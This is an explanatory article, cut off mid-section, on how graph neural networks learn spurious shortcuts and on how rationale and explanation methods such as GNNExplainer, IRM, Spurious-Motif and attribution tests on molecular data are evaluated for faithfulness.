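# Invariant rationales and spurious correlations in graph neural networks

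## Graph neural networks, rationales and shortcuts

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, a set of objects and the links between them. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, and other researchers apply them to social networks and power grids. Because it is hard to see how a GNN reaches a prediction, many methods also supply a rationale, a small subgraph offered as the reason for the prediction. High accuracy does not guarantee a good rationale. If an irrelevant substructure happens to occur mostly in graphs with a certain label, a GNN can predict the label from that substructure, score well, and then fail on graphs where that pattern no longer holds. Researchers who work on invariant rationales try to train GNNs to rely on the part of the graph whose relation to the label holds wherever the data come from, and to show that part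 as the rationale.

### From a molecule to a prediction

Nitrobenzene is a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) attached to one of them. Without its hydrogen atoms, it makes a graph of nine nodes, one per atom, and nine edges, one per bond. Each node starts with a vector of features, such as its chemical element. The task in graph classification is to predict a single label for the whole graph. The version of the MUTAG dataset that Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues used in *GNNExplainer* (2019) contains 4,337 molecules, each labeled by whether it causes mutations in a species of *Salmonella*.

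A GNN computes its prediction by message passing. In each layer, every node collects the vectors of its neighbours, merges them by a sum or a mean, and combines the result with its own vector through a function with learned weights. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, write the step as

$$h_u^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_k \cdot \mathrm{aggr}(\{h_v^{(k-1)} : v \in N(u) \cup \{u\}\})\big)$$

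Here $h_u^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $u$ after layer $k$, $N(u)$ is the set of its neighbours, $W_k$ holds the learned weights, and ReLU is a common non-linear function that sets negative numbers to zero. After the last layer, a READOUT function, usually a sum or a mean, pools the node vectors into one vector for the graph. A classifier then turns that vector into a probability for each label.

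In nitrobenzene, the carbon bonded to the nitro group receives information about the nitrogen in the first layer and about the two oxygens, which are one bond further away, in the second. After a few layers, the vector of a ring carbon also describes other atoms. This makes it harder to identify a rationale from the network, because the node that a method highlights may have passed on information that came from other nodes.

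### Explaining afterwards and explaining by design

A post-hoc explainer looks for the rationale of a model that somebody has already trained. GNNExplainer is the standard example. It leaves the GNN unchanged and searches for a small subgraph that preserves the GNN's prediction. The number of subgraphs grows exponentially with the size of the graph, so Ying and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no choice of edges with a mask. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and let $M$ be a matrix of adjustable numbers of the same size. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps each entry of $M$ to a value between 0 and 1, and multiplying entry by entry gives $A \odot \sigma(M)$, a copy of the graph in which every edge has a strength. Gradient descent then adjusts $M$ to minimize

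$$-\log P_f\big(Y = \hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big)$$

where $f$ is the trained GNN, $X$ the node features and $\hat{y}$ the label that the GNN predicted for the full graph. Extra penalty terms keep the mask small and push its entries towards 0 or 1. A threshold removes the weak edges at the end, and what remains is the rationale.

On synthetic graphs with a planted pattern that determines the label, GNNExplainer recovered the pattern 17.1% more accurately on average than the gradient-based and attention-based methods that Ying and colleagues compared it with. On MUTAG, it highlighted carbon rings and the groups NH₂ and NO₂, which are known to be mutagenic. Both evaluations compare the mask with the structure that determines the label, not with the structure that the GNN used. The two structures are the same only if the GNN has learned the intended rule.

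A self-explaining GNN produces its rationale on the way to the prediction:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

The extractor $e$ gives each node or edge of the graph $G$ a relevance score, usually between 0 and 1, and keeps either those above a threshold or a fixed share of the highest-scoring ones. The classifier $g$ predicts the label from the remaining subgraph. Both parts are normally GNNs. The design is attractive because the classifier receives only the rationale, which should therefore be the reason for the prediction. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, examined whether this holds for several such models and found limitations in both the models and the available measures. One gap follows from the formula itself, since the extractor reads the whole graph. Anything in the graph can influence which subgraph it selects, and through that selection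 the prediction, without appearing in the rationale.

### Causal and spurious subgraphs

Nothing in either design makes the rationale the part of the graph that a chemist would call the cause. To say what that part is, the literature uses a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the former helps to determine the latter. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, draw it with a causal part $C$, a spurious part $S$, the graph $G$ and the label $Y$:

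$$C \rightarrow Y, \qquad C \rightarrow G \leftarrow S$$

The graph contains both parts, but only $C$ determines the label. Chen and colleagues (2022) use nearly the same diagram and add the environment $E$, which influences $S$ but not $C$. They treat $C$ and $S$ as hidden factors that generate the causal and the spurious subgraph. Their example of a causal subgraph is a functional group, a small cluster of atoms that gives a molecule a certain property regardless of the species or laboratory test.

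A shortcut becomes available when $S$ correlates with $Y$, which can happen in two ways. Suppose that the nitro group makes a compound mutagenic, and that a supplier sells nitro compounds mostly with a long carbon chain attached. The chain then depends on the cause ($C \rightarrow S \leftarrow E$). It predicts the label, but adds no information once we know whether the nitro group is present. Now suppose that a laboratory stores every compound that tested positive as a chloride salt, so that a chloride ion appears in its graph. The ion then depends on the label ($Y \rightarrow S \leftarrow E$). If the test sometimes gives a false positive, the ion matches the test result even when that result is wrong, so it contains information about the label that the nitro group lacks.

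Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the situation with the chain *fully informative invariant features* (FIIF) and the one with the salt *partially informative invariant features* (PIIF). Chen and colleagues carried the names over to graphs, with these equations:

| | Label | Spurious part | Once $C$ is known |
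|---|---|---|---|
| FIIF | $Y := f_{\mathrm{inv}}(C)$ | $S := f_{\mathrm{spu}}(C, E)$ | $S$ adds nothing about $Y$ |
| PIIF | $Y := f_{\mathrm{inv}}(C)$ | $S := f_{\mathrm{spu}}(Y, E)$ | $S$ can still add information about $Y$ |

The equations omit random noise, which is essential for PIIF. If $C$ determined the label without error, $S$ could add no information about the label.

Ahuja and colleagues give a small example of why a model can use a FIIF shortcut. Let a cause $x$ and a spurious feature $s$ both take the values 0 and 1, let the label equal $x$, and let $s$ agree with $x$ most of the time. The rules "predict 1 if $x \geq 0.5$" and "predict 1 if $x + 0.5s \geq 0.75$" are both correct on all four combinations of $x$ and $s$. Ordinary training minimizes average error on the training data, which gives no reason to prefer the first rule. If $s$ takes the value 2 in a later environment,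 the second rule predicts 1 even where $x$ is 0. In graphs, training can actively favor the shortcut, since the spurious subgraph may be easier to learn. Wu and colleagues make this argument for synthetic graphs in which a house-shaped pattern mostly sits on a tree-shaped background.

It is still unclear how common each route is. Ahuja and colleagues hold that most human-labelled datasets are FIIF, because annotators look at the object and ignore the background. Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that both routes are common and can mix within one dataset. The answer matters for the choice of method. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) argues that methods that limit the information in the rationale can deal with FIIF shifts but not with PIIF shifts.

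All of this assumes that a graph can be divided into a part that matters and a part that does not. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) points out that the field makes this assumption without stating it. The two parts would be hard to separate if, for example, a nitro group's effect depended on the rest of the molecule.

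### The invariance principle

If the diagram is right, the probability of the label given the causal part, $P(Y \mid C)$, is the same in every environment, while $P(Y \mid S)$ can vary. Under the invariance principle, the predictor is therefore trained to use only relations that stay the same across environments. The aim is to keep error low even in the worst environment, whether or not it appears in the training data.

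Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the idea with photographs of cows. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, in another 90%. A model trained on the pooled pictures may rely on the grass. Kept apart, the two collections reveal that the link between cows and grass is strong but unstable. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) makes use of that difference:

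$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{i} R_i(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R_i(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } i$$

$\Phi$ converts the input into a representation, $w$ is a classifier that works on this representation, and $R_i$ is the average error in environment $i$. The goal is to find the representation with the lowest total error among those for which a single classifier is optimal in every environment. Without this constraint, the formula describes ordinary training.

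Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the constraint with a numerical example. A variable $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The noise in $X_1$ and $Y$ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from both variables gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ weights of 1/11 and 10/11 in the first environment, and 1/21 and 20/21 in the second. Most of the weight goes to $X_2$, the effect of $Y$, and the best weights differ between environments. When $X_1$ is the only predictor, its best weight is 1 in both. IRM therefore drops $X_2$, although including it would lower the training error. Because the constrained problem is difficult to solve exactly, in practice they replace the constraint with a penalty that grows as the classifier moves away from the optimum in any environment.

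Later work narrowed the claim considerably. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) contains a simple setting in which IRM selects an invariant predictor that generalizes worse. Ahuja and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the kind of shortcut. They cite two versions of a dataset of coloured handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label during training but not afterwards. IRM improved on ordinary training by 50% when colour held information about the label that the digit's shape lacked (PIIF), but failed just as ordinary training did when the shape held all the information about the label (FIIF). It failed because, as in the example with $x$ and $s$, the mixed rule is also optimal in every training environment. The rule therefore satisfies the constraint, and even infinitely many environments of that kind would not exclude it.

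IRM is harder to apply to graphs in practice because it requires a label for the environment each training example came from. Graph datasets often lack these labels because assigning them takes expert knowledge. When Chen and colleagues trained GNNs to distinguish house-shaped from ring-shaped patterns in biased synthetic data, neither ordinary training nor IRM produced models that generalized. Most methods designed for graphs since then have tried to work without environment labels.

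### Plausible and faithful rationales

A rationale is plausible if it matches the subgraph that people believe to be the true cause. It is faithful if it shows what the model used or, as *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) puts it, "all and only the elements responsible for the prediction". This distinction lets us tell three failures apart.

In one case, the model uses a shortcut and the rationale correctly identifies it. For example, if a GNN predicts mutagenicity from the carbon chain, the rationale highlights the carbon chain. The rationale is useful because it exposes the fault in the model. Wu and colleagues designed their method to prevent this failure.

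A model can also use the cause while the rationale shows something else, in which case anyone who trusted the rationale would discard a sound model. Post-hoc explainers run this risk because they search for a rationale from outside the model. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) measures the gap by comparing the GNN's prediction on the original graph with its prediction on the part the explainer kept, and derives upper bounds on the difference for several explainers.

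Some self-explaining GNNs give a rationale that could not have produced the prediction. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes models whose rationale is a node that occurs in every graph, so its presence cannot distinguish one class from another. The extractor infers the label from the rest of the graph and encodes it in the choice of node.

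For the invented nitro compounds, the possible combinations look like this:

| The GNN relies on | The rationale shows | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| nitro group | nitro group | yes | yes |
| carbon chain | carbon chain | no | yes |
| nitro group | carbon chain | no | no |
| nitro group | an atom present in every graph | no | no |
| carbon chain | nitro group | yes | no |

The last row is the most worrying because a chemist who inspected the rationale would approve the model. Azzolin and colleagues showed that this can happen by deliberately training self-explaining GNNs whose rationales closely matched the human-defined answer, even though the models also relied on attributes that the rationales left out. A high plausibility score is therefore weak evidence about the model, though many papers on self-explaining GNNs report one.

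A short rationale can also be unfaithful. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either would be enough for the prediction, a rationale that shows only one of them is short and chemically correct, yet removing that group does not change the prediction. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves that for some tasks a minimal subgraph of this sort has zero faithfulness. Tests of faithfulness usually change the graph outside the rationale, which should leave the prediction the same (sufficiency), or inside it, which should change the prediction (necessity).

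Faithfulness matters for generalization as well as for how far a reader can trust the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) argue that a GNN may extract exactly the right causal subgraph and still fail in a new environment if information from the spurious part of the graph reaches the prediction by another path.

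## Spurious-Motif: a dataset whose background predicts the label

A clean test of shortcut learning needs graphs whose labels have a known cause, so Wu and colleagues generated 18,000 of them and called the dataset Spurious-Motif. Each graph joins a small pattern, the motif, to a background, the base. The motif is a cycle, a house or a crane, and it alone determines the label. The base is a tree, a ladder or a wheel. A GNN that works as intended predicts the label from the motif alone and outputs the motif as its rationale.

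### How the bias enters the data

Let $C = 0, 1, 2$ stand for cycle, house and crane, and let $S = 0, 1, 2$ stand for ladder, tree and wheel. For each training graph, Wu and colleagues pick the motif uniformly at random and then draw the base from

$$P(S = s \mid C = c) = \begin{cases} b & \text{for the partner base, } s = c \\ (1-b)/2 & \text{for each of the other two bases} \end{cases}$$

The number $b$ is the probability that a motif appears on its partner base. If $b$ is 1/3, all bases are equally likely and the base contains no information about the label. At $b = 0.9$, 90% of the houses appear on trees, 5% on ladders and 5% on wheels. The label depends only on the motif, and the base also depends on the motif, so the base is a FIIF shortcut.

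A classifier could use only the base, predicting "house" for every tree, "cycle" for every ladder and "crane" for every wheel. At $b = 0.9$, this rule is right on about 8,100 of the 9,000 training graphs, or 90%. It is right on about 2,000 of the 6,000 test graphs, or 33.3%, because their motifs and bases are paired at random. A rule that recognizes the motif scores 100% on both sets.

In Spurious-Motif, the cause and the background are separate pieces of each graph, but they may not be separate in real graphs. Wu and colleagues describe a case that their approach does not cover, in which every graph consists of several copies of one motif and the spurious feature is whether the copies connect in a line or a ring. Removing the spurious part would then also cut into the motifs.

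### Why training can settle for the base

The base rule still makes errors on 10% of the training graphs and the motif rule makes none, so a perfect search for the lowest training error would not stop at the base. But the base is easier to learn, as Wu and colleagues argue, and a short calculation shows how much a GNN gains from it. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A model that knows nothing has a loss of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. A model that knows only the base, and states the right probabilities, has a loss of

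$$-b \log b - (1-b) \log \frac{1-b}{2}$$

This comes to 1.04 at $b = 0.5$, 0.82 at $b = 0.7$ and 0.39 at $b = 0.9$. In the most biased version, the GNN can therefore use the base to remove almost two thirds of the loss before it learns anything about motifs. Most of the remaining loss comes from the about 900 graphs with an unusual pairing, and a large network may memorize some of them.

The extractor of a self-explaining GNN learns from the same loss. If it happens to pass the base to the classifier, the loss falls and training reinforces that choice. Even when the extractor selects the motif, the loss does not penalize it for including the base, because a classifier can be just as accurate with both as with the motif alone. Ordinary training does not require the rationale to contain all the information the graph has about the label. A rationale consisting only of a tree would fail this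 requirement, since the house outside it predicts the label better than the tree does.

### Accuracy and precision

Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary GNN and several models that produce a rationale. The attention model learns a weight for each neighbour's message, and those weights serve as the rationale. The pooling models (ASAP, Top-k Pool and SAG Pool) score parts of the graph and keep only the high-scoring ones between layers. Wu and colleagues compared each rationale with the planted motif using Precision@5, the share of the five highest-ranked edges that belong to the motif. Each cell below gives test accuracy in percent, followed by Precision@5 where the model has a rationale.

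| Model | Balanced | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 0.7$ | $b = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.99 | 39.69 | 38.93 | 33.61 |
| Attention | 43.07 / 0.183 | 39.42 / 0.183 | 37.41 / 0.182 | 33.46 / 0.134 |
| ASAP | 44.44 / 0.187 | 44.25 / 0.188 | 39.19 / 0.186 | 31.76 / 0.121 |
| Top-k Pool | 43.43 / 0.215 | 41.21 / 0.207 | 40.27 / 0.212 | 33.60 / 0.148 |
| SAG Pool | 45.23 / 0.212 | 43.82 / 0.198 | 40.45 / 0.201 | 33.60 / 0.136 |

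With ordinary training, accuracy falls by more than nine points between the balanced and the most biased version, to almost exactly what the base rule would score. Random guessing would also score 33.3%, so the last figure alone does not prove that the GNN used the base. The steady fall is better evidence, because only the pairing in the training data changes from column to column. Wu and colleagues used an unbiased validation set to decide when to stop training, so an unlucky stopping point does not explain the fall. A user with only biased data would not have such a set.

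At $b = 0.9$, none of the attention or pooling models beats ordinary training. Some pooling models look better at $b = 0.5$, but their scores vary by six or seven points between runs. DIR, the method Wu and colleagues propose, reaches 39.87% at $b = 0.9$, which is better than the others but still low.

In the balanced column, the GNN has no shortcut to learn, yet its accuracy is only 42.99%, ten points better than guessing. A likely reason is that the test graphs are much larger than the training graphs. Wu and colleagues deliberately gave them larger bases, so the average graph grows from 25.4 nodes in training to 88.7 in the test. Their GNN averages all node vectors before it predicts, and the five nodes of a house make up about 20% of an average training graph but less than 6% of an average test graph. The node features are random and offer no other clue. An accuracy of 34% on Spurious-Motif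 therefore reflects a change in size as well as a change in correlation, and the effect of the bias is visible only in comparison with the balanced version.

Precision@5 also calls for careful interpretation. A score of 0.2 means that one of the five top-ranked edges belongs to the motif. A house has six edges, so choosing edges at random would score about 0.17 on a graph of average training size (35 edges) and about 0.05 on one of average test size (131 edges). Precision is already this low in the balanced version, where the base does not predict the label, and it hardly changes up to $b = 0.7$. At $b = 0.9$ it drops by roughly a quarter to a third. Most of the gap to a perfect score must therefore come from something other than the shortcut, such as an extractor that ranks edges badly.

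### When the planted motif is the wrong answer key

Suppose a GNN trained at $b = 0.9$ predicts "house" whenever it finds a tree, and we apply a post-hoc explainer to that prediction. A faithful explainer should return the tree, which would give it a Precision@5 of 0 because none of the tree's edges belong to the motif. An explainer that returned the edges of the house would score 1, even though those edges had no influence on the prediction. A benchmark that ranks explainers by how well they match the motif would therefore rank the unfaithful explainer higher.

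The comparison makes more sense for a self-explaining GNN, because its designers want the model itself to use the motif. A low score means that the model and its rationale together fall short of that aim. A post-hoc explainer has no control over what the GNN learned.

Researchers noticed the problem before Spurious-Motif appeared. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, a paper on evaluating GNN explainers, states the objection in its title. *Zorro* (2021) calls it a dilemma and compares collecting the true explanation of a prediction to asking the trained model what it was thinking. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that a weak model may use an entirely different rationale from the planted one, and that a graph may contain several rationales that each suffice for the correct label. It also warns of the opposite error, in which a trivial method such as picking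 a random node or edge can recover the planted answer in some benchmarks.

High accuracy doesn't show that a GNN has learned the intended rule. In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) trained three kinds of GNN on four synthetic datasets, and the best model of each kind reached 100% accuracy in training and testing. One of the datasets, BA2Motif, attaches either a house or a ring of five nodes to a random graph. The house has one more edge than the ring, so the average degree (the average number of edges per node) is 2.08 in graphs with a house and 2 in graphs with a ring. A GNN can therefore classify every graph correctly without recognizing a house. The average degree also separates the classes perfectly in two of the other datasets, although nobody had planted a shortcut there.

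Fontanesi and colleagues scored explanations by how well they ranked the nodes of the supposed cause above the others, with 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. They tested two explainers on a graph echo state network, which applies one layer repeatedly and leaves its internal weights untrained. Against the planted motifs in these three datasets, the explainers scored between 0.70 and 0.81. When the nodes of degree greater than 3, which raise the average degree, were treated as the cause instead, the same explanations scored between 0.99 and 1, so the motifs alone would have made them look mediocre. For another kind of GNN, the graph isomorphism network, the same change lowered one explainer's score on BA2Motif from 1 to 0.41, as one would expect if that model did recognize the house.

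The evidence is indirect, because Fontanesi and colleagues inferred the rule from the explanations and did not change a graph's average degree to see whether the prediction changed. One of their two explainers, Integrated Gradients, also gave perfect scores against the degree rule for models that may not have used it. They suspect that it favours high-degree nodes whenever the node features are meaningless. The other explainer, CAM, shows this pattern less strongly, and its scores for the echo state network rose to 1 on all three datasets.

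There is also evidence in favour of planted answers. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compares two ways of scoring explainers on three datasets with known motifs. One measures how well the explanation matches the motif, and the other measures how necessary and sufficient the explanation is for the model's prediction. The two rankings of explainers were strongly correlated, as we should expect when the GNNs have learned the intended rule. The result supports the planted answer for such models, but does not extend to a GNN that has learned to predict from the base.

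Before scoring an explainer on Spurious-Motif, we can check whether the prediction changes when we detach the house from its tree and attach it to a wheel. If it does, the house is not the whole reason for the prediction, and the planted motif is the wrong standard. *GInX-Eval* instead removes the edges that an explainer marks as important, retrains the GNN on what is left, and measures how much information the removed edges held. It also applies this test to planted explanations. On Spurious-Motif, retraining could mislead because it measures what a model could learn from the remaining data, which may differ from what the original model used. If we removed every motif at $b = 0.9$, a new GNN could still be right on 90% of equally biased graphs by using the bases, even if the original GNN had relied on the motifs.

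### Edges that have nothing to do with the label

In the datasets above, the GNN used structure that at least correlated with the label. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, examined what happens when the edges contain no information about the label at all. They chose a GNN that is able to ignore edges:

$$h_u' = \sigma\Big(a + W_1 h_u + W_2 \sum_{v \in N(u)} h_v\Big)$$

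Here $h_u$ and $h_u'$ are the vectors of node $u$ before and after a layer, $\sigma$ is a non-linear function and $a$ is a learned constant. The matrix $W_1$ acts on a node's own vector and $W_2$ on the sum of its neighbours' vectors. If $W_2$ is zero in every layer, the edges have no effect. A GNN that uses one matrix for a node and its neighbours together cannot remove the effect of the edges in this way.

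Bechler-Speicher and colleagues use a synthetic task called Sum, in which each graph has 20 nodes with 128 random features each. The label depends only on a weighted sum of the features over all nodes. The edges are random, and each pair of nodes is connected with probability 0.5. They trained the same GNN once with these edges and once with none, and accuracy was 94.5% with edges and 97.5% without. Setting $W_2$ to zero would have given the GNN with edges the better solution, but training did not produce those weights. Accuracy also changed when they kept the node features and changed only the type of random graph, which would not happen if the GNN ignored the edges.

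On real molecular data, removing the edges raised accuracy from 58.2% to 64.2% on Enzymes, where the task is to classify each enzyme as one of six types. On Proteins, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.1%, which is less than the variation between runs.

The explanation lies in how gradient descent chooses among solutions that fit the training data. For a simplified GNN with one linear layer, training tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. Consider graphs in which every node has $r$ neighbours. Added up over the whole graph, the neighbours' features are then $r$ times the nodes' own features, so the output depends only on the combination $w_1 + r w_2$. If the task requires this combination to equal some vector $v$, the GNN could set $w_1 = v$ and $w_2 = 0$. The smallest weights that achieve the same result are

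$$w_1 = \frac{v}{1 + r^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{r\,v}{1 + r^2}$$

and their total squared size is $\lVert v \rVert^2 / (1 + r^2)$. With five neighbours per node, that is 1/26 of the squared size of the solution without edges. Training therefore puts most of the weight on the neighbours, because each feature enters the neighbour sum five times and a small weight there has a large effect.

The trained model gives node $i$ a weight proportional to $1 + r \deg(i)$, where $\deg(i)$ is its number of neighbours. This does no harm when all nodes have the same degree, since every feature is then multiplied by the same factor. But in a star of 20 nodes, the centre has 19 neighbours and every other node has one. With $r = 5$, the centre gets a weight of 96 and each outer node a weight of 6, so one node can decide a label that should depend equally on all of them. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained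 such a GNN on graphs with five neighbours per node. It classified graphs with 10 or 15 neighbours per node perfectly, but its accuracy on stars was 75.9%. They also proved that for some pairs of training and test graphs, the error is at least 25% even after training on infinitely many examples.

A GNN can therefore use irrelevant structure even when its dataset is balanced. The Sum task is another example of a misleading answer key, because its true rule involves no edges but a faithful explanation of the trained GNN would have to include them.

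The proofs cover only linear GNNs, although several non-linear ones, including attention models, showed the same tendency in experiments. Edges can still be useful. On a benchmark for molecules that inhibit HIV, the same type of GNN scored 78.2 with edges, while a model without them scored 69.5 (both are areas under the ROC curve, in percent). Bechler-Speicher and colleagues recommend always training a model without edges for comparison. They also added edges between nodes with few neighbours to make the degrees more equal, and marked these edges so that the GNN could distinguish them from the original ones. Accuracy on Enzymes rose from 58.2% to 61.0%, still below the model without edges. On Proteins it rose from 73.1% to 75.5%, slightly above that model's 74.1%, which suggests that the original edges contained useful information that the GNN had not used.

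## Molecular binding data: shortcuts found in practice

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, so a standard task for GNNs is to predict whether, or how strongly, a small molecule (the ligand) binds to a given protein (the target). These data have no planted motif, and chemists often know the true cause of binding only in part. The molecules are also far from a random sample, because chemists choose which ones to test using what they already know about binders. Several groups have examined whether models trained on such data learned about binding or about how people assembled the data.

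### Known rules on real molecules

One way to know which parts of a molecule determine its label is to keep real molecules and replace their labels with ones generated by a known rule. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (McCloskey, Taly and colleagues, 2018) defines 16 artificial binding rules and applies them to molecules from ZINC, a public database of compounds. Under one rule, a molecule "binds" if it contains a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring. Each rule specifies up to four functional groups that must be present or absent. To keep the data balanced, every combination of present and absent groups contributed 1,200 molecules, so a rule with three groups had eight combinations and 9,600 molecules. About 10% of them formed the test set.

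For each rule, they trained two GNNs, a graph convolution model (GC) and a message passing neural network (MPNN). They then used Integrated Gradients to give every input feature a score:

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

$F(x)$ is the predicted probability that molecule $x$ binds, and $x'$ is an empty molecule with all features set to zero. The method moves from the empty molecule to the real one in small steps and adds up each feature's effect on the prediction. The starting point should be neutral, so McCloskey and colleagues included the empty molecule in the training data, labeled as a binder half the time, until the GNN gave it a probability of 0.5.

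They measured the explanation by the attribution AUC, the probability that an atom belonging to the rule gets a higher score than an atom that does not. For groups that must be absent, they reversed the sign of the scores. The model AUC is the probability that a binder gets a higher prediction than a non-binder. For both, 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. Each cell in the table below gives the model AUC followed by the attribution AUC.

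| Rule for "binding" | GC | MPNN |
|---|---|---|
| naphthalene | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 / 0.77 | 1.0 / 0.61 |
| primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 / 0.70 | 0.99 / 0.60 |
| fluoride, unbranched alkane, and either a primary amine or no alcohol | 0.999 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.66 |

The GNNs classified almost every test molecule correctly, but for the longer rules the scores often fell on the wrong atoms. Either Integrated Gradients had misrepresented the GNN, or the GNN had learned a different rule. To find out which, McCloskey and colleagues altered the atoms with unexpected scores. One molecule with an amine, an ether and a phenyl ring had a predicted probability of 0.97, and some of its high scores lay on other ring atoms. After they changed those atoms and moved the amine one carbon further away, the probability fell to 0.20, although the molecule still obeyed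 the rule. For the last rule in the table, changing an irrelevant carbonyl group's double bond to a single bond lowered one molecule's predicted probability from 0.97 to 0.018. They found at least one such failure for every rule with a low attribution AUC.

These failures are good evidence that the explanations exposed a fault in the GNNs. The test set could not reveal it because its molecules came from the same database and had the same accidental correlations, even after careful balancing. However, a molecule altered by hand may be unusual in other ways. McCloskey and colleagues warn that an impossible structure can change a prediction just because it is impossible, so a chemist has to check each alteration. They also chose the examples by following the scores, so the examples show that failures exist but not how common they are.

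McCloskey and colleagues next tried the method on a real target, the protein ADRB2. Under one chemical hypothesis, its ligands need a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain attached to a positively charged amine. Of the ADRB2 molecules in the public dataset DUD-E, 934 fit this pattern and 14,290 did not. A GC model trained to separate the two groups reached a model AUC of 1.0, but its attribution AUC was 0.11, far worse than random. Only the charged nitrogen consistently received a high score. The pattern has nine atoms, and a ranking that put the nitrogen first and the other eight atoms last would score 1/9, or 0.11. When they altered a molecule so that it no longer fit the pattern, the model still gave it a probability of 0.995.

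In this case the shortcut was part of the rule itself. The nitrogen was enough to separate the two groups in the data, so training did little to make the GNN use the rest of the rule. The experiment shows that a GNN trained on these molecules may not learn the hypothesis about ADRB2 even if it is true. It does not test whether the hypothesis is true, because the labels came from the hypothesis and not from measurements.

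The problem also affects models simpler than GNNs. *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) applies the same kind of test to models, such as logistic regression and random forests, whose input is a list of a molecule's fragments. These models also had very high AUCs but poor attribution scores, and tests on altered molecules again confirmed the weakness.

### Testing a suspicious explanation

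An explanation can also describe a whole class instead of a single graph. GNNInterpreter, a method that Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, introduced, generates a graph $G$ that the trained GNN assigns to class $c$ as strongly as possible:

$$\max_{G} \; \phi_c(G) + \mu \, \mathrm{sim}_{\cos}\big(\psi(G), \bar{\psi}_c\big)$$

Here $\phi_c$ is the GNN's score for the class and $\psi(G)$ is the vector it computes for the graph. The second term rewards similarity to $\bar{\psi}_c$, the average vector of the training graphs in that class, and $\mu$ sets the term's weight. Without this term, the search can end at a graph unlike any the GNN was trained on.

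One of Wang and Shen's synthetic datasets, called Motif, contains graphs with nodes in five colors. Each graph is labeled by which of four motifs it contains, if any. A GNN classified 99.6% of the test graphs correctly. For two classes, the generated graph was exactly the planted motif. For the other two, House-X and Complete-4, it was a different pattern, but the GNN still assigned it a probability of 1. After comparing the generated House-X pattern with the real one, they suspected that the GNN relied only on how many neighbors of other colors certain nodes had.

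A mismatch of this kind could mean that the GNN learned the wrong rule, or that the generator produced a graph that reveals little about how the GNN treats ordinary inputs. To test their suspicion, Wang and Shen drew eight false motifs that fit their description of the rule. They attached each of these, and the true House-X, to the same node in each of 5,000 base graphs. The GNN classified 4,990 of the graphs with the true motif as House-X. With the false motifs, it still predicted House-X for 2,749 to 4,403 of the 5,000 graphs (55% to 88%), depending on the motif, and assigned the rest to the class without a motif.

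The base graphs were identical in all nine sets, so only the attached motif can account for the differences. The experiment confirmed that the GNN often accepts false motifs, but the suspected rule only partly explains what it looks for. Under that rule alone, the GNN should have accepted the false motifs as readily as the true one, yet it rejected about a third of them. For Complete-4, six of the seven false motifs misled the GNN.

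On MUTAG, GNNInterpreter's pattern for mutagenic molecules contained five nitro groups, which is reassuring, but they were partly a product of the similarity term. When Wang and Shen removed that term, the new pattern contained no nitro groups and the GNN scored it considerably higher. They reasonably regard such graphs as too far from real molecules to be informative. The pattern for harmless molecules had no distinctive feature, and the GNN classified random graphs as harmless with an average probability of 0.93. It seems to predict "harmless" whenever it finds no evidence of mutagenicity, in which case no subgraph can serve as the reason for the prediction.

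### DUD-E and the missing protein

The ADRB2 molecules came from the *Directory of Useful Decoys: Enhanced* (DUD-E), a dataset widely used to train and test drug discovery models. It covers 102 targets and contains 22,886 ligands known to bind (actives) and more than a million decoys, which count as non-binders. Its designers chose decoys that resemble the actives in their physical properties but differ in structure.

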